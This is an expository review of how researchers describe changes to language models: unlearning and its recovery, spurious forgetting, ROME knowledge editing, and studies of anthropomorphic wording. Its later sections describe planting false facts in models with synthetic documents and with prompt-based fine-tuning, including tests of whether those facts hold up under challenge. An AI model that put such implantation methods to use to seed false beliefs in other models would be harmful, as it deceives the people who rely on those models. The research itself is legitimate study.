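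After unlearning, both models were useless, and it was hard to tell from their accuracy that one would recover. The difference was clearer in their activations. Xu and colleagues measured how far each layer's activations had moved from their original position, along the two directions in which they originally varied most, and averaged the distances over the layers. On text from the forget set, the average was about 12 at the moderate rate and 133 at the high one. After retraining, it was 1.4 and 105. These averages come from only four runs and vary a lot, but the gap between the two conditions is large. Their explanation is that a small change near the output can ruin the final scores while leaving the earlier computation almost unchanged.

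They sort outcomes by whether retraining reverses the loss and whether the edit also damages other abilities. The moderate edit was reversible but damaged everything. The high-rate edit was irreversible, but it destroyed the model's other abilities along with the target information. A privacy officer wants an irreversible loss confined to the forget set, which none of the main experiments produced.

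Prompting tricks and quantization (rounding the weights) also failed to restore the models that had collapsed but could recover. If answers come back after quantization, the information was in the weights, but if they don't, a different test may still find it.

### Newer methods that aim at lasting removal

Zhang and colleagues tried to prevent rounding from undoing the unlearning by making larger changes to fewer parts of the model. For one version of gradient ascent, the overlap with the novels stayed at zero after rounding to 4 bits, where it had previously risen to 17.9. But the model's score on a truthfulness test fell from 35.1 to 0.2, and its score on factual questions fell from 6.7 to zero. Other combinations did less damage, and the researchers warn that the method is very sensitive to its settings.

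Xu and colleagues found one case of forgetting that they call "seemingly irreversible", using a method that updates only the weights with the most influence on the forget set. Accuracy on that set fell from 78.9% to 37.8%, and rose only to 46.9% after retraining on half of the text the model was meant to keep. Accuracy on the text to keep fell by about 10 points. The "seemingly" is warranted because the retraining included nothing from the forget set. It is also hard to judge 37.8% without knowing what a model that never trained on those texts would score.

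TULIP, the method from Kim and colleagues, starts from an experiment that transplants activations. They ran the copy of Llama that lacked the invented authors, and at one layer replaced its activations at the last position with those from the copy that had trained on them. Accuracy on the missing answers rose from 61% to 100%. The later layers could therefore turn an answer into words even though that model had never trained on it. Kim and colleagues conclude that unlearning should stop the answer from forming and leave these later layers alone. (*Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) applies the same general technique to measuring how deep an edit goes.)

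TULIP estimates the layer at which the answer has formed, which varies by question, and trains the weights so that the activations there are at right angles to the direction that raises the answer's score. Kim and colleagues report that the result withstands rewording and quantization. They use TOFU's statistical comparison with a retrained model, in which a higher value means less evidence of a difference. When a tenth of TOFU's fictional authors were to be removed, TULIP scored 0.72 on the largest Llama model, and the best older method scored 0.16. On a smaller model, TULIP scored 0.16 and an older method scored 0.37.

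These numbers are promising but don't establish that the information is gone. A high value means only that the test found no clear difference. The model had also learned the invented authors by fine-tuning, which Deeb and Roger found to be the easier case. Activations at right angles to one direction can still encode the answer along another.

*Unlearning at Scale* (2025) claims "state-exact" deletion in models with billions of parameters by deterministic replay. If a replay repeats the recorded training without the deleted data, it should produce the retrained reference itself, so nobody needs to infer from the model's output what its weights contain. The method requires keeping the training records and repeating part of the training.

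### Losing an old task by learning a new one

Engineers usually call accidental loss "catastrophic forgetting". In 1989 the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen called it "catastrophic interference", and the older name is better because it points to a cause. Interference means that training on a new task changed weights that an old task also uses, which made performance on the old task worse.

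A model with two weights can show forgetting. Its output is $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, and both weights start at 0. The first training example pairs the input (1,1) with the target 2. Training moves both weights equally, since both inputs are 1, and stops when each weight is 1. Training then switches to a second example, which pairs the input (1,0) with the target 0. Only the first weight affects this output, so training lowers that weight to 0 and leaves the second at 1. The model now gives the correct output for (1,0), but its output for (1,1) has fallen from 2 to 1.

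The weights (0, 2) satisfy both lessons exactly, but training didn't reach that solution because the second round took no account of the first. Alternating the lessons would approach it. Another round on the first lesson gives (0.5, 1.5), and another on the second gives (0, 1.5), so the first answer is 1.5. After two more rounds it is 1.75, and it continues towards 2. Engineers do the same thing on a larger scale when they mix some old data into new training.

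The example also shows that interference needn't remove information. Suppose the correct first answer had been some other number $t$. The first lesson would have left the weights at $(t/2, t/2)$, and the second at $(0, t/2)$. The model's answer would be wrong, but anyone who knew how it had been trained could double the second weight to recover $t$. By Deeb and Roger's definition, all the information is still in the weights. A third lesson, that (0,1) should give 0, would set the weights to (0,0) whatever $t$ was, and so remove the information.

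### Performance that comes back

Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, asked which of these happens in a language model. They invented 200,000 people, each with a birthday, a university, an employer and three other attributes. They trained a new model on statements about 100,000 of them, then on questions and answers about the same people, and finally on questions about 20,000 people who had not appeared in its earlier training. Because all the facts were made up, the model could not infer anything about the first group from the second.

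Within 150 steps of the start of the last stage, accuracy on the first group fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. To find out whether the facts were gone, the researchers used much the same design as Deeb and Roger. They briefly retrained the model from various points in training on questions about half of the first group, then tested it on the other half. When retrained from points within those 150 steps, the model still scored nearly 100%, and when retrained from the end of the last stage, it scored 96%. The comparison understates the recovery, because the scores after retraining required the whole answer to match, while those before it required only the first token.

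Zheng and colleagues call this "spurious forgetting", and attribute it to lost "task alignment", the ability to apply stored knowledge to a particular task. The model does perform worse on questions about the first group, but the conclusion that it has lost the facts is spurious. The researchers' description of performance as the sum of task alignment and knowledge can only be loose, because a model that didn't know a birthday would fail to give it however well aligned it was.

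They also looked for the cause in the weights. The first 150 steps of the new training changed the weights in nearly the same directions as the earlier question-and-answer training had, and worked against that training. When they froze the lowest layers during the new training, accuracy on the old task was 44%, compared with 11% without freezing and at most 22% with the other techniques they tried that did not reuse old data. So changes in those layers caused part of the loss, but a large gap remained even with the layers frozen.

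*Real Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2025) proposes that the alignment is often only a few tokens deep. On this account, the internal representations stay intact but no longer connect properly with the output layer, so an answer goes wrong at its first tokens. That would explain how 150 steps can spoil so many answers and a little retraining can restore them.

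### Choosing between "removed", "suppressed" and "interfered with"

Each of these words needs different evidence:

| Description | Measurement that supports it |
|---|---|
| Suppressed | After a deliberate edit, the model no longer outputs the information under the prompts tested |
| Suppressed but not removed | The information returns after a change that could not have supplied it, such as rounding, or retraining on independent facts |
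| Removed | Under several different attempts at recovery, the edited model does no better than one that never trained on the information |
| Interfered with | Performance on an old task falls during training on a new one, and protecting the weights that both use reduces the fall |

A claim that information has been removed is always provisional unless the engineers retrained the model without the data, because it depends on which recovery methods people have thought of. A probe that finds nothing is particularly weak evidence of removal. Deeb and Roger point out that probes trained on the activations of RMU models do poorly, although adversarial prompts can still extract information from those models.

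A report of accidental loss may need two descriptions, because "interfered with" describes a cause, while "removed" and "suppressed" describe a result. In the experiment with invented people, training on the new group interfered with answers about the old one but removed little or none of the information behind them. "The model forgot" leaves out both findings, and an engineer who relied on it would teach the model all 100,000 biographies again when a short round of questions would be enough.

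## "Knowledge editing": a changed association described as a changed belief

An engineer may want to replace a fact in a model instead of removing it. A prime minister leaves office, say, and retraining the whole model to reflect this would cost too much. Knowledge editing means changing a trained model's weights so that it gives a different answer about a chosen fact. (Some engineers also use it for unlearning, by putting a plausible falsehood in place of dangerous information.)

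The best-known edit changed where a language model placed the Eiffel Tower, from Paris to Rome. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method used, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). On the project's web page, Meng and colleagues report making a small change to the weights of GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, based on a single sentence placing the tower in Rome. When a prompt then mentioned travelling to the tower from Berlin, the model's continuation treated it as being in Rome, and when a prompt asked about nearby sights, the model listed places in Rome. Meng and colleagues write that "knowing differs from saying" and describe their aim as editing a model's "belief in a specific fact".

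"Knowledge" is an odd word for this, because in ordinary English nobody can know that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. "Belief" allows for falsehood, but it leads a listener to expect certain behavior. Someone who came to believe that the tower was in Rome would infer that visiting it means going to Italy, and would notice that it can't also be in Paris. She would also stand by her answer if asked whether she was sure, at least until she saw better evidence.

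### Tracing a fact through the model

To decide which weights to change, Meng and colleagues ran an experiment called causal tracing on GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. It involves three runs of the same prompt, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should complete with "Seattle". In the first run, they record all the activations. In the second, they add random noise to the numbers that represent "The Space Needle", which usually spoils the answer. In the third, they add the same noise but restore one activation to its value from the first run. If the right answer becomes more probable, that activation carried information the answer depends on. The size of the recovery is the indirect effect:

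$$\text{IE} = P_{\text{restored}}(o) - P_{\text{noisy}}(o)$$

where $o$ is the correct answer. If noise cuts the probability of "Seattle" from 0.9 to 0.001 and restoring one activation raises it to 0.3, the indirect effect of that activation is 0.299.

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the activation at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. At that token, the contributions of feedforward layers had a peak effect of 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Meng and colleagues inferred that feedforward layers in the middle of the model take in a representation of the subject and output memorized facts about it, which attention later copies to the end of the prompt.

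### Writing a new value into one layer

The second half of a feedforward layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, $W$. Meng and colleagues treat this matrix as a store that returns a value $v$ when it receives a key $k$, so that $Wk \approx v$. The key is a list of numbers that stands for the subject, such as the Eiffel Tower, and the value is a list that encodes facts about it. ROME forces the matrix to return a new value for one key while disturbing the other pairs as little as possible:

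$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

Here $k_*$ is the subject's key, averaged over 50 short random openings so that it doesn't depend on the words before the name. A search procedure finds the new value $v_*$ by adjusting the layer's output until the model predicts "Rome", while keeping its continuation of "Eiffel Tower is a" much as it was. $C$, which Meng and colleagues estimate from Wikipedia, records which keys are common in ordinary text. The added matrix is "rank one" because it is a column of numbers multiplied by a row. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) uses this structure to identify a model's edited layer.

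An example with two-number keys shows why an edit may change other answers. Let $C$ be the identity matrix, which drops out of the formula, let the tower's key be (1,0), and let $d = v_* - Wk_*$ be the change the edit has to make. The update then adds $d$ times the first number of the incoming key. For the tower, it adds $d$, as intended. For another landmark with the key (0.6,0.8), it adds $0.6d$, an unintended change. For a landmark with the key (0,1), it adds nothing.

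A realistic $C$ reduces the unwanted shift. Suppose ordinary text contains many keys like the second landmark's, so that $C$ is 10 along the direction (0.6,0.8) and 1 at right angles to it. The shift then falls from $0.6d$ to about $0.09d$, but doesn't disappear. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) attributes the side effects of edits mainly to correlations of this kind between a model's representations.

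Meng and colleagues tested the method on CounterFact, their collection of 21,919 false statements. For GPT-2 XL, they measured how often the new answer became more probable than the true one, and how often the true answer stayed ahead for similar subjects that the edit shouldn't touch:

| Method | New answer ahead, edited prompt | New answer ahead, reworded prompt | True answer ahead, similar subjects |
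|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

ROME was the only method tested that did well on all three measures. This supports the claim that the model hadn't merely learned to repeat one sentence. But a reworded prompt still contains the subject's name, so it still produces a key close to the edited one.

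### A tower in two cities

*But is it really in Rome?*, a blog post, reports tests of ROME using prompts that leave out the edited subject's name. After the Eiffel Tower edit, the model responded to a prompt about Rome with text about the Colosseum, and it still mentioned the Eiffel Tower when given a prompt about Paris. Another edit changed the native language of the French actress Danielle Darrieux to English. The model gave English when the prompt named her, but still gave French when the prompt identified her by one of her films.

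These failures follow from the formula, since the update has little effect unless the input produces a key like $k_*$. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that their edits work in only one direction. "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" needs a separate edit from the same statement with the Space Needle first.

The post also found changes that were too broad. An edit that changed the source of cheese from milk to cow dung also affected neighbouring keys, lowering the probability of "milk" for cheeses such as cheddar and feta. But a prompt about "fromage", the French word for cheese, gave the same answer as before. In a case the post takes from another project, a model edited to place the Louvre in Rome completed "Louvre is cool. Barack Obama is from" with "Rome".

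*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) turned such checks into a benchmark, RippleEdits. Its "ripple effects" are the other facts that ought to change when one fact does. If an edit moves a tower to Rome, for example, the model should also place it in Italy. Prominent editing methods often failed to make these related changes consistently, even though the benchmark tests at most two steps of inference. The problem was still open in 2026, when *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* returned to it.

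People also sometimes miss the consequences of what they know. Someone who knows that a friend has moved may still drive to her old house, but he will usually correct himself when asked where she lives. The edited model's output, by contrast, placed the tower in either city, depending on the prompt.

### Where tracing points and where editing works

ROME's edits seemed to confirm the tracing results because they worked well in the layers that tracing had picked out. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this connection one fact at a time. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J answered correctly, then edited each fact at several layers. If where a fact is stored determines where to edit it, edits should work best in the layers where tracing shows a large effect for that fact.

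They found no such pattern. The correlation between tracing effect and editing success was −0.13 at layer 6, the usual choice for this model, and near zero in most other layers. The choice of layer accounted for 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result raised this only to 94.8%. Tracing placed many facts outside the layers that engineers usually edit, but editing the usual layers still changed the answers.

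The 94.7% is weaker evidence than it sounds, because ROME's average success was above 96% in every layer tested except the last. Most of the variation probably came from that one layer, which left little for tracing to predict. The paper's further experiments are stronger evidence. With other editing methods and other goals, including erasing a fact, the choice of layer accounted for 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

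Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override information from others: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Meng and colleagues had already conjectured that any middle layer could hold any fact. So the finding undermines the inference that a fact is stored where an edit succeeds, but it doesn't refute causal tracing, which may still show where a model carries a fact during a run. ROME is based on the observation that any matrix can act as a store of keys and values, and *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) applied it to several matrices in a model with a different architecture. Engineers can also skip the tracing. *CounterMoral* (2026), for example, uses ROME to edit moral judgements at a software package's default layer.

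A phrase like "we edited the model's knowledge of the tower" therefore overstates even the change to the weights. It suggests that the engineers found the old fact and replaced it, when they may have added something that outweighs it.

### Whether there is a right way to revise

Ripple-effect tests rest on the assumption that we know what should follow from a new fact. In *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (2024), Hase, Hofweber and colleagues question this assumption and list 12 open problems. Several come from philosophical work on belief revision, the study of how a rational agent should adjust its beliefs to new information.

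An edit that makes Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau compatriots doesn't determine whether both are American, both Canadian, or both something else. If the new fact is that the moon is made of cheese, it is hard even to list the consequences, such as whether the Apollo astronauts brought back cheese and reported it as rock. How much a new fact should change other beliefs also depends on what the agent already believed, and Hase and colleagues knew of no earlier work on editing that took a model's other beliefs into account.

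These puzzles also arise for people, but others are specific to language models. Pretraining text comes from many writers who disagree, so a model may be more like a simulator of many speakers than a single speaker. If so, it is unclear whose belief an edit changes. Fine-tuning pushes the model towards one consistent set of claims, though nobody knows how far. Neither stage trains it to revise old answers when new information arrives. So there is little reason to expect that a few training steps on the title of Beyoncé's latest album will make the model rationally revise everything connected with it. However, there is some evidence that models sometimes rely more on training sources that have proved informative.

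Even the strength of a belief can be measured in two ways. A model might give the answer "Cowboy Carter" a probability of 80%, or it might always output "Cowboy Carter, I am 80% sure of it". An edit that raises the answer's probability to 95% needn't change the confidence the model states.

To get a definite standard for judging edits, they built an artificial world in which some facts make others more likely, and trained a small model from scratch on statements about it. Suppose 70% of the graduates of a certain architecture school are architects, compared with 5% of everyone else. If an edit gives a woman of unknown occupation a degree from that school, the probability of "architect" should rise from 5% to 70%. They calculated these targets exactly using a Bayesian model, which updates probabilities by the standard rules. After editing, the language model's probabilities consistently diverged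 from the targets. The edits failed even where the right answer was known, so poorly defined goals don't fully explain the failures.

### Implanting a fact with thousands of documents

ROME starts from one sentence, whereas synthetic document fine-tuning uses thousands of texts. A language model writes articles, textbook passages and other documents as if a false statement were true, and engineers train the target model on them much as in pretraining. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder et al., 2025) compared this technique with direct edits and with putting the false statement in the prompt. It tested 24 false statements, mostly in Llama 3.3 70B, using 40,000 synthetic documents and as many ordinary web pages for each statement. Without the web pages and a marker in front of each synthetic document, the model tended to bring up the false statement in answers to unrelated questions.

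They measured what they call "belief depth" in three ways that come close to the expectations set out above. Generality is whether the model uses the fact in tasks that don't mention it. If the false fact is that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, they ask the model for smart-oven software, safety rules for a commercial bakery, or an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget. Robustness is whether the model's answers stay consistent with the fact when it is challenged. In one test, the prompt includes a warning that the model has just been trained on something false and an instruction to reason from first principles. In another, a second model generates arguments against the fact over four turns. The third measure uses probes to check whether the activations for the false statement resemble those for true ones.

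Direct editing with AlphaEdit, a newer method than ROME, did poorly throughout. It often implanted one aspect of a story without the rest. Prompting did well on generality, but the models often abandoned the fact under challenge. The synthetic documents did well on both, except for the most implausible facts:

| Kind of false fact | Example | Under challenge | Could stricter probes tell it from true statements? |
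|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Mostly held | No |
| Event before the training data ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Mostly held | In two cases out of five |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Mostly held | Yes |
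| Gross error | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often gave way | Yes |

The probe results in the last column come from a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. Researchers trained these stricter probes on implanted facts as well as natural ones, looking for any single direction that separates false from true. A successful probe doesn't prove that the model "disbelieves" the implanted fact. As Slocum and colleagues point out, the synthetic documents contain more words of surprise than ordinary web pages, and the probe may be detecting that difference. The ordinary truth probes may err in the other direction, since they classified most of the prompted facts as true even though models given those prompts often dropped the facts when challenged.

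Longer reasoning, up to about 1,200 tokens, also had hardly any effect on the implanted facts in a different model, Qwen3-32B. In one reply, the model mentioned that 350°F is common advice but still chose 450°F.

The comparison with AlphaEdit is uneven. AlphaEdit expects single-sentence facts, so the researchers had to break each story into separate edits, while the other technique used 40,000 documents. Those documents also described a world in which the false fact was true, including some of its implications. When the model later mentioned a hotter oven in a safety rule, it may have been drawing on a document about bakery safety rather than working out a consequence. This explanation is less likely for the software tasks, which looked very different from the documents.

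### Facts that the model never trained on

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, avoid part of this problem by using "believes" only to mean that the model treats a fact as true. They fine-tuned one model, Qwen3-8B, on documents about thousands of false facts, each document preceded by a statement of its fact in a marked part of the prompt. They then put a false fact that no training document had mentioned in the same part of the prompt, and tested whether the model treated it as true.

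Their "belief rate" is the share of replies that act on the fact without naming the prompt as its source. On simple questions, it rose from 0.09 for the original model to 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after 10,000. On questions about consequences and on rough estimates, the model came close to one trained on 10,000 documents about the specific fact, except when the fact concerned an event after its training data ended. It was weaker when a user asked whether it was sure and then said that authoritative sources disagreed.

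The rule about sources makes this measure stricter than the ordinary standard for belief. A person who says "I read that the shop closes at six" usually believes it. The original model often used the fact in the prompt too, but it almost always cited the prompt, and each reply that did so counts as a failure. Sutradhar and Roger then trained the model further with a reward for using the fact and never citing the prompt. They acknowledge that this makes a high belief rate harder to trust, because they had trained the model on what they were measuring.

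They therefore also used a "Jacobian lens", which estimates the words that activations in the middle of a model make it more likely to produce. In the original model, the lens showed many words such as "wrong" and "incorrect" for a false fact. In the trained model, it showed about as few of these words for a false fact in the marked part of the prompt as for a true one. This counts against the idea that the trained model was only acting as if the false fact were true, although it could still represent falsity in a way unrelated to those words.

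Training on documents about a single fact also made models worse at saying whether something like Hogwarts was "real or fictional". Training with facts in the prompt preserved most of this ability. We wouldn't expect a person who picked up one false belief about concrete to become less sure that Hogwarts is made up, so calling the result "an implanted belief" leaves out part of what the training did.

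### "Belief" or "association"

The best case for "belief" defines it as a tendency to answer and act in certain ways, with no claim about experience. Slocum and colleagues cite Dennett, whose intentional stance allows this use. Under this definition, a model that believes cakes bake at 450°F should use that number in a recipe, in oven software and in an argument with a sceptic. Such predictions held for many of the implanted facts. "Association" would describe those results poorly, because no single pairing of subject and answer covers them all. No one has shown that the training wrote one such pairing into one layer, either.

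For ROME, "association" gives readers more accurate expectations than "belief" does. It suggests that the new answer will depend on the subject's name, that the reverse question will need its own edit, and that the change may affect subjects with similar keys. All of this happened, and "belief" would have suggested otherwise. Meng and colleagues use "association" in their title, though they also refer to belief on their web page. "Weight update" is safer still because it applies to every method here, but it doesn't describe how the answers changed.

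A disposition can also appear in some contexts and not others, and saying that a model "believes" something tends to hide this. After training on documents about the inverse cube law, a model used the law to solve physics problems, but it correctly identified the law as false when asked to find the errors in a text that stated it. Asking whether the model really believes the law adds nothing to these two results. An engineer who needs to predict the model's behavior should ask which test is closer to the intended use.

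## What the choice of words does to readers and to research

An engineer can check a word like "belief" against test results, but most people who hear that a model "hallucinated" or "unlearned" something have only the word to judge by. Critics of using mental terms for models worry about what these people will conclude. Researchers have tested some of these worries, but mostly with descriptions of what a system can do rather than words for its errors.

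### Two descriptions of the same product

Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024), in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, invented 16 products, paired them by type, and wrote two short descriptions of each. For example, a stock-picking app "remembers" a customer's preferences and "understands" the news in one version, but "encodes" the preferences and "processes" the news in the other. The 954 participants saw one product of each pair in the mental wording and the other in the plainer wording. They then answered one or both of two questions: which product they would be more likely to trust for their own use, and which they thought would give its users better output.

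People chose the mental version in 2,544 of 4,985 choices about their own use, or 51.0%, close to the 50% expected if the wording makes no difference. Treating the choices as independent, the 95% confidence interval is about 49.6% to 52.4%, so a large overall effect in either direction is unlikely. In choices about better output, the share was 50.9%.

An average near 50% can hide opposite effects, so Inie and colleagues also looked at each product type. They distinguished four kinds of language, and in a second study they gave each product type a different kind. These are the shares of choices about personal use that went to the mental version:

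| Product type | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Recommender apps | 57.3% (thinking) | 54.2% (acting) |
| Personal assistants | 55.8% (thinking) | 55.7% (acting) |
| Self-driving vehicles | 51.6% (acting) | 48.9% (biology) |
| Military drones | 43.0% (acting) | 49.5% (biology) |
| Legal advice | 47.0% (biology) | 50.2% (communicating) |
| Health diagnosis | 48.1% (biology) | 52.1% (communicating) |
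| Tutors | 52.3% (communicating) | 46.9% (thinking) |
| Clothes shopping | 50.9% (communicating) | 52.8% (thinking) |

In both studies, people leaned towards the mental wording for recommender apps and personal assistants, whichever kind of mental wording it was. They seemed to dislike it for drones in the first study, but not in the second. With this many comparisons, a few should stand out by chance, but the combined results for recommender apps and personal assistants are probably too strong to be due to chance.

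The experiment has limits as a test of mental words in general. The plainer versions still contained some mental language, because the researchers replaced only the kind they were testing. Participants had to pick a product even if they trusted neither, and several wrote that they had chosen the lesser of two evils. None of the descriptions mentioned a mistake.

### Machines, tools and companions

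In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) varied the whole message instead of a few verbs. In November 2024 they assigned 470 American adults without specialist knowledge to watch one of three videos, each under five minutes, or no video. One video explained how language models generate text, another covered the tasks they suit, and the third presented them as companions with intentions. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, the extent to which such models have each of 40 mental capacities.

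The companion group's ratings averaged 2.76, compared with 2.40 for everyone else. The difference remained when the researchers left out the five capacities the companion video had mentioned. Yet the companion group trusted the models' output less than the group that watched the tool video (4.31 against 4.77). People can apparently see more of a mind in a program without trusting it more, which fits the null result from Inie and colleagues.

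A second study, in August 2025, measured behavior by giving 604 participants eight difficult factual questions, each with an answer from a fictitious system called Theta. Half of the answers were wrong, and half contradicted themselves. One stated that people can dive at the sunken city of Port Royal and then that the authorities have banned diving there. Participants agreed with Theta about 75% of the time, whichever video they had watched. But the video about machines made people warier of the contradictory answers. Its viewers agreed with 57% of them, compared with 62% for all participants.

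This is some evidence that a technical account makes readers more careful, at least with errors they can see on the page. Across all groups, people agreed with 80% of Theta's wrong answers and 71% of its correct ones. That gap could be due to chance, and Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the videos changed it. The invented honeybee citation doesn't contradict itself, so someone who had watched the machine video might be no better at catching it. The video also taught viewers how the models work, which changing a word in a news story would not do.

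Other influences may well be stronger than the description. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions* (2026), Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues studied more than 2,000 conversations with language models. They found that a model's apparent warmth and its apparent grasp of the user's point of view predicted both how humanlike people found it and how much they trusted it. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 31% of participants reported that encountering hallucinations had greatly reduced their trust, while 49% reported no change. If the errors themselves don't change the trust of about half of users, the word for those errors may not affect it much either.

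### Who gets the blame

There is stronger evidence that wording affects blame than that it affects trust. *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* found that describing AI systems as agents led people with little experience of AI to see them as more humanlike, and led people at every level of experience to hold AI companies less responsible for the systems' mistakes.

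*It's the AI's fault, not mine* reports that people blame an AI more when they perceive a mind in it. In one of its experiments, some participants read about an AI called Tony, a "fun-loving guy" who plays the guitar and can make intentional decisions, while others read about "the AI" or "the algorithm". Everyone then divided 100% of the responsibility among five parties, so blaming the AI more meant blaming at least one other party less. But the description of Tony differs from the others by much more than a verb. It includes the claim that he makes intentional decisions, which gives a reader who accepts it a reason to blame him.

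Marwala, writing for the United Nations University, and Hicks and colleagues, writing in Scientific American, complained that "hallucination" shifts blame away from developers. The experiments lend support to this complaint, but none of them varied the word "hallucination", and neither article measured the effect. A direct test would show two groups the same invented citation, call it a "hallucination" for one and a "false reference" for the other, and ask whom they blame. The claim about stigma needs a separate test.

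Replacing the verb might not help either. "The model fabricated a reference" presents the program as an agent as much as "the model hallucinated" does, and "fabricated" also suggests intention. If that framing is what shifts the blame, a writer would have to change the subject of the sentence, for example to "the company's chatbot software".

### How AnthroScore measures mental language

To find out how often researchers write about programs as if they were people, Cheng, Gligorić and colleagues (2024), in *AnthroScore*, developed a measure that doesn't need a list of mental words. It blanks out the name of the system in a sentence and uses a small language model to estimate which pronoun would fit the gap:

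$$A = \ln\frac{P(\text{he}) + P(\text{she})}{P(\text{it})}$$

If the probabilities for the blank in "___ refused to answer" are 0.5 for "he", 0.2 for "she" and 0.1 for "it", the score is $\ln(0.7/0.1)$, or about 1.9. For "___ has seven billion parameters", "he" and "she" might have a combined probability of 0.01 and "it" a probability of 0.4, which gives a score of about −3.7. A positive score means that the sentence suits a person better than a thing.

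Cheng and colleagues report that the scores agree with human judgements. The scores rose steadily over 15 years of research papers, and papers about language models had the highest. News headlines scored higher than the papers they reported on.

Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, counted the abstracts that contain at least one sentence with a positive score for anthropomorphic language. Among nearly 159,000 computer science papers, the share rose from 34% in January 2023 to 40% in December 2024. Among papers that mention large language models, it rose from just over 40% to 48%. In a separate collection of papers on language processing, interpretability was one of the topics with the highest rates, even though its researchers look for mechanisms.

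Counting abstracts this way makes the result easy to read, but it makes the count depend on how often each abstract mentions a model. If each mention has a 10% chance of scoring above zero, an abstract with three mentions has a 27% chance of being counted, and one with five has a 41% chance. So part of the rise could come from abstracts mentioning models more often. The measure also doesn't track particular words, so it can't show whether "hallucinate" or "unlearn" is spreading.

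### Whether the words steer research

Ibrahim and Cheng argue more broadly that mental language brings assumptions into research. One is that models work best when they do things as people do. For instance, chain-of-thought prompting, which has a model write out its steps in words before answering, helps with complex problems. But researchers have also had models feed their activations back in as input without turning them into words. Ibrahim and Cheng consider this a promising direction obscured by the assumption that models should think like people. Another assumption is that exams written for people are good tests of models. Such exams can miss faults that people don't have, such as doing worse on a task because it was rare in the training text.

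These examples show that alternatives exist, but not that researchers with a different vocabulary would have found them sooner. Ibrahim and Cheng also credit human analogies with some of the field's successes, including chain-of-thought prompting itself, and want researchers to use both ways of thinking.

They argue that "hallucination" obscures how the errors arise, and that readers apply the word according to whether an output is useful, not whether it is correct. The second claim doesn't fit most definitions in use, which refer to facts or to a source text. As for the first, Kalai and colleagues, Lindsey and colleagues, and Ferrando and colleagues all studied "hallucination" and still looked for statistical or internal causes. The word may have slowed such work, but nobody has measured whether it did.

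The evidence of confusion between papers is better. Papers define "confabulation" in nearly opposite ways, and the later papers that used TOFU rewarded models as "unlearning" when they merely didn't disclose information. The shared words may not have caused these problems, but they made them harder to notice.

### The case for human terms

People can defend mental words without claiming that models have minds. Dennett illustrates the intentional stance with a chess program. We can predict its next move more easily by supposing that it "wants" to protect its queen than by working through its code, and the prediction is no worse if the program wants nothing. The argument is stronger for language models, because even specialists can usually trace only part of the computation and ordinary users can't trace any of it.

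But the stance is a poor guide to errors, because it predicts what a rational agent would do given certain information and aims. In the Karpathy case, Claude credited Karpathy with a famous paper he didn't write. An agent that wanted to be accurate and was free to decline should have declined, as Claude did when asked about Batson. We could say afterwards that Claude believed Karpathy wrote the paper, but our only evidence for that belief would be the error it is supposed to explain. The mechanistic account did better, since it led the researchers to expect that weakening certain features would make the model abstain, and eventually the model did.

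The stance does no better at explaining Eldan and Russinovich's Harry Potter edit. If the edited model doesn't know who Harry Potter is, or knows and wants to hide it, it should fail to identify him in Russian as well as in English. Saying that it knows only in Russian just restates the results.

Murray Shanahan and colleagues suggest describing a chatbot's side of a conversation as role play. On this view, a chatbot that outputs "I'm certain" is producing a line that suits its character, and there need not be anyone who is certain. Freire and colleagues endorse this view as a way to separate performance from inner life. Ibrahim and Cheng have doubts about mental language, but they recommend the role-play metaphor for its precision.

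Role play explains why the model's answer about Karpathy confidently named a paper from the right field, since a well-read assistant would do the same. It doesn't explain why the model answered instead of declining, because fine-tuning has also taught the assistant to decline. Role play suits the Harry Potter edit better, because someone who hears that the model now plays a person who has never read the novels will expect it to slip out of character now and then, as it did. The danger is that the listener will also imagine an actor who knows the truth and is pretending.

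Another defence is that models learn from text people wrote, and developers build them to converse with people. Ibrahim and Cheng acknowledge that some human framing may therefore be inevitable and even desirable. Some training methods include first-person statements about values, such as always trying to tell the truth. Ibrahim and Cheng accept that these statements can produce the intended behaviour efficiently, though they may also bring unwanted humanlike habits. If describing a character to a model changes its behaviour, words for character should help predict that behaviour.

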